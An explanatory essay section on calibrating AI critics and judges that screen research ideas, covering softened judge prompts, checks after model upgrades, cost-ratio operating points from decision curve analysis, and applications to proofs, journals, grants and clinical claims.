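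The restatements need checking as well as the verdicts. Suppose the first stage adds a control to 30 of 100 plans that lack one, but only 24 of those controls are marked as added in the record. The other 6 plans would appear sound when they reach the strict test, so A would be about 6% even if that test made no mistakes.

### Softening a critic without missing the worst flaws

After softening a critic that rejects too much, one should check that it still rejects the worst ideas. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 AI judges. Each judge flags one kind of failure in the tools' output, such as false claims or excessive praise, and a flag corresponds to rejecting an idea. Most of the flags were wrong. A second model re-examined 140,000 of them and failed to confirm 94%.

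The team rewrote many of the instructions to tell judges to flag only unambiguous failures, or only failures that dominate the whole response. For example, the judge for excessive praise had flagged any response with three phrases of praise. Under the new instructions, the praise must also crowd out the teaching. The team also chose the best model for each judge and, for 16 of the 21 judges, required three to five runs to agree before raising a flag, the reverse of the any-objection rule.

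To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures. The final judges flagged all of them, including some that the original judges had missed. On a separate set of 2,482 ordinary and borderline cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of them that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

Rewriting the instructions probably contributed more than repeating the runs. For three of the judges, the team first changed only the number of runs, and requiring three runs to agree cut their flags by about 40%. These judges flagged at most about 2% of cases in a single run, so three independent runs would almost never have agreed on a false flag. Since flags fell by only about 40%, most of the judges' mistakes evidently recurred from run to run.

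The improvement may be smaller on new cases, because the team chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases. Some judges also had few severe examples. The smallest set had 12, and a judge that caught all of them could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues left borderline failures out of the severe set, so a perfect score on it doesn't show that a judge still catches moderate failures.

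Someone softening a critique prompt could keep a similar set of plans with glaring flaws, such as training on the test data, and discard any wording that leads the model to accept one. This would catch a prompt that has become far too lenient, but it can't replace measuring A on ordinary flaws.

### Checking a new model before it replaces the old one

A new version of the model can change the strictness even if the prompt stays the same. At MagicSchool, upgrading the model that judged factual accuracy cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to establish that the tools themselves hadn't become worse.

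New versions of a model aren't always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored research proposals from Ho and colleagues' benchmark under the same prompt. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of selected proposals, but the difference on the larger set was small enough to be chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, yet wrote a specific justification for each one.

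The new versions also ranked the proposals differently. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the version. Two runs of the same version also disagree, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points to the change. A new threshold can't undo this, because it doesn't change the order of the proposals.

Zhang and Yang therefore propose three checks, in this order, using about 200 calls on a small labelled set:

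| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still separate ideas? | Over half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed ideas differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use the new model |
| Is the ranking the same? | The old and new models agree less than two runs of either one do | Rescore all the ideas, or keep the old model |
| Has only the threshold moved? | Over 10% of the verdicts change at the old threshold | Set a new threshold |

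The cutoffs are conventions that the researchers fixed after seeing much of their data. They then applied these cutoffs to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 labelled proposals, the new model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and changed 12.5% of the verdicts, enough to require a new threshold under the cutoffs. On the larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the verdicts changed. Adjusting the scores with the 48 proposals reduced the share of changed verdicts to 19%. The small set correctly showed that the new model was stricter but understated the shift, so a lab that depends on a particular A or D should measure both again on a larger set. The same applies to the number of runs and the limit on objections, because a setting that suited the old model may be too strict or too lenient for the new one.

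A model that fails the first check may still be usable if it is asked only to list defects. When Zhang and Yang tried this with Mistral Small 3.2, the number of defects it listed separated clean from flawed proposals by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for its scores. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning also restored some of the lost variation.

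## Choosing an operating point when the two errors cost different amounts

The tradeoff curve is the same whether a false acceptance wastes an afternoon or harms a patient. To choose a point on it, we also need the base rate π and the cost ratio r, which is the harm from one false acceptance divided by the harm from one false dismissal. An r of 2 means that accepting a flawed idea is twice as bad as dismissing a sound one, while an r of 0.1 means that dismissing one sound idea is as bad as accepting ten flawed ones.

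### Expected cost and the slope rule

An idea is sound with probability π, and the critic then dismisses it with probability D, at a cost of 1. It is flawed with probability 1 − π, and the critic then accepts it with probability A, at a cost of r. So the expected cost per idea, in units of one false dismissal, is

cost = πD + (1 − π)Ar.

Passing every idea has an expected loss of (1 − π)r, and rejecting every idea has an expected loss of π. A critic is worth using as a filter only if its expected loss is lower than both.

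Now suppose we relax the threshold a little, so that A rises by a small amount a and 1 − D rises by a small amount b. The change saves πb in false dismissals and adds (1 − π)ra in false acceptances. It pays as long as b/a, the slope of the ROC curve at that point, is greater than r(1 − π)/π. The curve is normally steep at the strict end and flat at the lenient end, so we should keep relaxing the threshold until

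slope = r(1 − π)/π.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same rule for medical tests, where treating a patient corresponds to accepting an idea. When false acceptances are very harmful or sound ideas are rare, the best operating point is on a steep part of the curve, which means a strict critic.

A single idea should pass if the odds that it is sound are greater than r, or equivalently if its probability of being sound is above r/(1 + r). That threshold is 50% when r is 1, 90% when r is 9 and 10% when r is 1/9. This rule requires accurate probabilities, whereas the curve depends only on how ideas are ranked. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by ten. The ranking and the area under the curve stay the same, but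 a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy he needs.

### What the neutral and strict prompts cost

Ho and colleagues provide two operating points for the average critic: an A of 74.0% and a D of 8.2% under the neutral prompt, and an A of 19.9% and a D of 63.8% under the strict one. In their set π is 0.58, so the odds that a proposal is sound are 1.40. The two prompts cost the same when

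r = 1.40 × (0.638 − 0.082)/(0.740 − 0.199) = 1.44.

The other boundaries come from comparing the neutral prompt with passing everything, and the strict prompt with rejecting everything. The last column repeats the calculation for a pile where one idea in ten is sound.

| Cheapest choice | r when π = 0.58 | r when π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | Below 0.44 | Below 0.035 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.44 to 1.44 | 0.035 to 0.11 |
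| Strict prompt | 1.44 to 2.55 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Reject everything | Above 2.55 | Above 0.20 |

In the benchmark, the lowest boundary, 0.44, is the odds that a proposal rejected under the neutral prompt is sound. If r is lower than that, even the rejected proposals are worth pursuing. The highest boundary, 2.55, is the odds that a proposal passed under the strict prompt is sound. If r is higher than that, even the passed proposals aren't worth pursuing.

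Averaging over models distorted d′ earlier, but it is valid here. The cost formula is linear in D and A, so the mean rates give exactly the average cost of the 12 critics. Individual critics can still be much better or worse than the average. When π is 0.58, using Claude Opus 4.6 with one of the two prompts has a lower cost than passing or rejecting everything for any r from 0.14 to 3.34. Kimi-Linear-48B passes flawed proposals slightly more often than sound ones under both prompts, so for any r and π, either passing everything or rejecting everything has a lower cost than using it.

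Summary scores imply a cost ratio. Accuracy weights the two errors equally (r = 1), which is one reason Chen and colleagues want AI auditors judged by their criterion and false alarms as well as their accuracy. Balanced accuracy is highest where the curve has a slope of 1, which is the best operating point only if r equals π/(1 − π). That ratio is 1.40 in the benchmark and 0.11 when a tenth of the ideas are sound, and hardly anyone who picks a prompt by balanced accuracy intends to set r this way.

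Rousson and Zumbrunn examined a model that predicts death from heart disease within 30 years, using data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died. The cutoff with the best balanced accuracy was a risk of 30.6%, which suits someone with a cost ratio r of 0.44. For users whose ratio differed even moderately from that, following the model at this cutoff was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

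### Weak critics and rare sound ideas

The average critic is useful when r is between 0.44 and 2.55 at one base rate, and between 0.035 and 0.20 at the other. In both cases the top of the range is 5.8 times the bottom. Making sound ideas rarer moves the range down but doesn't change this ratio. Only a better critic increases the ratio, which is 24 for Opus.

When one idea in ten is sound and both errors are equally bad, using the average critic is worse than rejecting every idea. Rejecting all of 100 ideas produces 10 errors, the 10 sound ideas dismissed. With the strict prompt, the critic dismisses about 6 of the 10 sound ideas and accepts 18 flawed ones, for a total of 24 errors. With the neutral prompt, it makes 67.

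The critic is most useful when passing every idea and rejecting every idea would do equal harm, and even then it reduces that harm by only π(1 − D − A) per idea, measured in false dismissals. In that case, either policy would do as much harm on the benchmark as 58 false dismissals per 100 proposals, and the critic under the neutral prompt would reduce that by about 10.

The two prompts may simply have bad thresholds. If each critic's impressions of sound and flawed ideas follow bell curves of equal width, we can calculate what it would do at its best threshold. The example below uses 1,000 ideas, 100 of them sound, with r = 1.

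| d′ | Sound ideas passed (of 100) | Flawed ideas passed (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (average critic, neutral prompt) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.33 (Opus, neutral prompt) | 16 | 9 |
| 2.00 (a hypothetical better critic) | 46 | 16 |

At its best threshold, the average critic rejects practically everything. Making it stricter or more charitable can't make it useful. Compared with rejecting everything, Opus would avoid 7 false dismissals per 1,000 ideas, and the better critic would avoid 30.

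Scannell and Bosley (2016) similarly see little point in making a poor drug screen stricter before improving it. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, they simulated candidates whose scores on a screening test correlated to varying degrees with success in patients. When successful drugs were rare, raising that correlation by 0.1 often increased the share of good candidates among those that passed more than screening ten times as many did.

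Adding more screens is also a poor substitute for a good one. In one simulation where each screen kept the top tenth of candidates, a single screen with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome needed 14 candidates per success, while a chain of three screens with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. A second screen can even lower the quality of the survivors if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly, which could happen when stacking several critics from the same model family. These results come from a mathematical model, not measurements of real screens.

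When the best operating point is to reject everything, the critic's pass isn't enough reason to spend money on a test. The lab needs better ideas, a better critic or a cheaper way to test.

### When the number of places is fixed

An automated system with computing time for 100 experiments will usually run 100 experiments. If they all take the same time, it doesn't need r. It should rank the ideas and test the top 100.

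With the same 1,000 ideas and the same bell curves, 100 ideas chosen at random would include 10 sound ones. The top 100 would include about 26 with the average critic, 42 with Opus and 61 with the better critic. So the average critic, which was useless as a filter when r was 1, more than doubles the number of sound ideas chosen. The system will fill the experiment slots anyway, so a false acceptance only displaces another idea.

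Scannell and Bosley note that a threshold also measures throughput. Keeping only the top 1% of candidates means screening 100 for each one kept, so a lab can be that strict only if it has plenty of ideas.

A charitable prompt therefore helps with a fixed queue only if it improves the ranking. The prompt should also ask for fine-grained scores, because ties leave part of the choice to chance.

If experiments differ in size, a reasonable rule is to rank ideas by their probability of being sound, times their value if sound, divided by the computing time they need. The system should leave a slot empty when the next idea's chance of success is too low to justify the electricity its experiment would use.

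### When the cost ratio is uncertain

People rarely know r to within a factor of two. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, dealt with this in medicine by plotting the benefit of a prediction model over a whole range of cost ratios. Their measure, net benefit, is the share of patients correctly treated minus the share wrongly treated, with the second share multiplied by the cost ratio. In the present symbols,

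net benefit = π(1 − D) − (1 − π)Ar = π − cost.

A decision curve is therefore the cost plot upside down.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate the idea with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, which makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (r = 1/9). In their invented example, 10% of the men have such a cancer, and a test catches 40% of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men. For this doctor, biopsying everyone and biopsying no one each do as much harm as 10 missed cancers per 100 men, while biopsying only the men who test positive does as much harm as 7. They plot the curve only up to a threshold of 20%, because they think it unreasonable for anyone to require a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

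The same calculation applies to the critics that Ho and colleagues tested. Each entry is the cost per 100 proposals at the benchmark's base rate, with one false dismissal as the unit.

| r | Pass everything | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 38.9 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 66.5 | 53.8 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 208.4 | 159.0 | 78.7 | 58.3 |

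Someone who is sure only that r is between 1 and 2 can't say which prompt is better. In the table, the strict prompt is worse than the best choice in this range by the equivalent of at most 10 false dismissals per 100 proposals, and the neutral prompt by at most 13. Since the weighted error total is linear in r, only the average of the plausible values matters. If that average is 1.5, the strict prompt is better by a little over one false dismissal per 100 proposals, so the user may as well pick either and put the effort into finding a better critic.

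Averaging ratios can mislead, though. If r is equally likely to be 1/4 or 4, its average is about 2.1, which makes false acceptances look twice as bad as false dismissals. But the average of 1/r is also about 2.1, which makes false dismissals look twice as bad. Estimating the two costs separately in hours or money, averaging each, and then dividing avoids this problem.

Vickers and colleagues add that a decision doesn't require statistical significance. Someone who has to catch a bus home should take the route with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't significant. Likewise, a lab that must choose a prompt today should take the one with the lower estimated cost and use the confidence interval to decide whether to label more ideas.

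### Who should set the cost ratio

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists should consider the consequences of error when judging a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The formula r/(1 + r) is a simple way to put a number on Rudner's "strong enough".

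The main reply is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever will act on it. Jeffrey (1956) gave an early version in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses*. For critique prompts, this means asking the critic for a probability instead of a verdict. A student and a hospital could then make different decisions from the same estimate of 70%.

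Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which could also be a mistake. This seems true but not very damaging, since someone given a slightly wrong probability can still weigh the consequences.

Douglas (2000) raises a stronger objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which is that scientists take inductive risks long before they state a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify unclear data and interpret the results. In animal studies of dioxin, a stricter standard for statistical significance means fewer false alarms and more missed harms. Someone who sees only the conclusion can't undo those choices. A critic makes a similar choice when it decides whether the student's phrase "matched insertions" implies a control, and it has already resolved that ambiguity by the time it reports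 a probability.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, answers that scientists can avoid such value judgements by stating their uncertainties explicitly, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel's practice doesn't avoid the problem.

It makes sense for a critique prompt to mostly follow the value-free side. Telling the critic what depends on its verdict is a poor way to convey r, since such messages shifted judges' thresholds by small and inconsistent amounts in the experiment on safety labels. The prompt should instead ask for a probability, with the threshold applied afterwards so others can see and change it. But Douglas's point still applies to gaps in a proposal, so the prompt should either state how to treat them or ask for two probabilities,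 one if the control exists and one if it doesn't.

### Costs in five settings

The rest of the section applies the slope rule to brainstorming, automated research, mathematical proofs, journals and grants, and clinical claims. Every r and π in this table is an assumption except the last π, which some evidence supports.

| Decision | r | π | Slope r(1 − π)/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a brainstormed idea for half a day | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
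| Run an idea in an automated queue | Set by capacity | 0.1 | – |
| Send a proof to a formal checker | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Rely on a proof without a formal checker | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Send a paper to reviewers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Treat patients on the basis of a preclinical claim | 10 | 0.11 | 81 |

The average critic in Ho and colleagues' test is useful only for slopes between 0.32 and 1.82. Below 0.32, accepting every idea gives a lower expected loss than using the critic, and above 1.82, rejecting every idea does.

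### Brainstorming with cheap tests

A student sorting through ideas for a small experiment is hurt by both errors. Trying a flawed idea wastes half a day, but dropping a sound one may be a much bigger loss, and the student will probably never find out, because few people go back to ideas they have dropped.

Suppose missing a sound idea is as bad as losing 20 half-days (r = 0.05) and 10 of 100 ideas are sound. Trying them all wastes 90 half-days on flawed ideas. With the neutral prompt, the student tries about 67 flawed ideas and misses an average of 0.8 sound ones, a total loss equivalent to 83 half-days. With the strict prompt, the total is 146 half-days. The neutral critic is only slightly better than no critic, and that advantage disappears if missing a sound idea is as bad as losing 30 half-days.

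Charitable wording suits this case. The student may get more from the critic's objections than from its verdicts, since adding a missing control takes only a few minutes. But running the experiment won't reveal that a control is missing, so the student should get a second, stricter critique of the plan before building on the result.

### An automated queue

In an automated system, the operator pays for wasted computing. If the system also writes up its results, those from flawed designs can mislead readers. Ho and colleagues built their benchmark because of this second danger, that agents without a good first filter will produce bad science faster.

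A rejection is easy to reverse here if the system keeps the idea and its score. When computing time becomes available, the system can run the rejected idea with the highest score.

A base rate of 58% sound ideas is probably too high for machine-generated ideas, because the benchmark's proposals come from papers that people thought worth finishing and submitting. If only a tenth of machine-generated ideas are sound, most experiments in the queue will be flawed even with a good ranking. With Opus's ranking, 58 of every 100 queued experiments would be flawed.

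The system therefore needs a second decision after the experiments, with its own cost ratio r. Ranking ideas is enough to decide which experiments to run. Before publication, r is much higher because readers may be the only later check, so a strict critic or a human should review the design again.

### Proofs with and without a formal checker

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if a small program, its kernel, has verified every step. The critic's false acceptances can't get past it, and cost only the work of translating an informal proof into Lean. If 100 wasted translations are as bad as losing one correct proof (r = 0.01), and a tenth of the attempts are correct, the required slope is 0.09. In the study of olympiad proofs, a single reading by GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 7.7% of correct proofs and accepted about 32% of wrong ones. That critic is worth using only for slopes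 above 0.11, so it is slightly cheaper to send every attempt to the checker. (Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted, since the kernel doesn't check that.)

When there is no formal checker, accepting a flawed proof harms the person who relies on it and everyone whose results depend on it. Dismissing a correct proof is less serious if the prover can try again. Koren works in economic theory, where researchers don't yet routinely formalise their results. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best model tested still "proved" about 29% of deliberately falsified theorems.

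Koren tried three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on one problem in designing incentives for honest grading. A single careful pass gave the most polished but least checked result. In the second version, another model tried to refute the claims and caught three false ones, including a claim that the scheme's budget would balance. The third version was organised like a research team, and its reviewer rejected an entire part of the project. This is one example, and Koren calls the resulting mathematics unverified.

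Even with the more thorough reading in the olympiad study, 16% of flawed proofs were accepted and 14% of correct ones were dismissed. If half the proofs are correct, the odds that a proof is correct after it passes are 5.4 to 1. That is a good reason to send the proof to a human expert. But if accepting a false lemma is ten times as bad as discarding a correct proof, the odds should be above 10 to 1 before anyone builds on the result.

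### Journals and grants

Journals make this decision at least twice, first when an editor decides whether to send a paper to reviewers and later when the journal decides whether to publish it. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a 2026 article, criticizes how editors make the first decision. It grants that early rejection saves scarce reviewer time, but reports that editors of the same journal agree only modestly about which papers to reject.

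Wrongly sending a paper to review takes a few people some hours, and the reviewers may catch the flaw. Wrongly rejecting a paper delays its authors. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed authors about 10,580 of their published ecology papers and found that each rejection added 234 days on average. If r is 0.2 and half the papers are sound, the slope is 0.2, and the average AI critic shouldn't reject anything at this stage. A journal with too few reviewers can rank the papers instead.

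The best-known evidence on editors' false dismissals comes from Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals, which published 62 of them. The editors generally made good decisions, but they rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review.

The journals accepted so few papers that picking at random from those that were eventually published would also have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the result is only weak evidence that editors are biased against outstanding work, though it doesn't show that they can recognise it either. Editors may also have rejected some of the papers because they didn't fit the journal.

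Paine and Fox found fewer mistakes in ecology. Only 3.8% of rejected papers were later cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. If that were the right measure of a good paper, the odds that a rejected paper was good would be 0.04, and rejecting it would be the better choice for any r above that. But most rejected papers ended up in less prominent journals, where papers are cited less, so 3.8% is probably too low. Compared with other papers in the journal that finally published them, 9.2% reached the top tenth, close to the 10% expected of any paper there. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found a similar gap at a journal of social simulation, where rejected papers that later appeared in other journals averaged 14 citations, compared with 34 for the papers the journal published.

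All these studies measure citations, not soundness, and none gives a value for r. But most of the rejected medical papers were later published elsewhere, which shows that rejection by a journal is usually reversible.

Rejecting a good grant proposal is hard to reverse. The applicant can try again next year, but without the money the work may never happen, leaving no citations by which to judge the rejection. If the panel funds a flawed project, the funder loses the money and another applicant goes unfunded. Because the budget is fixed, a panel should rank proposals, and it can use an AI critic's scores to do so without deciding how charitable the critic should be.

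### Clinical and safety claims

When a doctor acts on a false claim that a treatment works, the harm falls on the patient and is often irreversible. The base rate may also be low. According to *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, scientists at the drug company Amgen could confirm only 6 of 53 prominent preclinical cancer findings (11%), and a team at Bayer reported that about 25% of published preclinical studies could be replicated. These figures measure whether a finding held up, which is closer to truth than to soundness as defined here.

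With π at 0.11 and r assumed to be 10, a pass would have to multiply the odds by 81 before anyone should act on it. Among the models in Ho and colleagues' test that accepted any flawed proposals, the most informative pass multiplied the odds by 3.8, for machine-learning proposals under the strict prompt. Rewording the prompt cannot close a gap that large.

The same critic can still help decide which claims deserve a trial. A false acceptance at this stage can waste the trial's budget and put volunteers at some risk, but an ethics board, a regulator or the trial itself may still catch the error. This makes r far lower than 10, so a neutral or charitable critic may be the right one for the first list of candidates.

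The instruction "be strict with safety claims" is also ambiguous, because which error is worse depends on the claim. If the claim is that a chemical is safe at a certain dose, wrongly accepting it exposes people to harm, so r is high. If the claim is that the chemical causes cancer, wrongly accepting it leads to needless regulation, while wrongly dismissing it leaves people exposed. In that case r may be well below 1, and a strict prompt is more dangerous than a lenient one.
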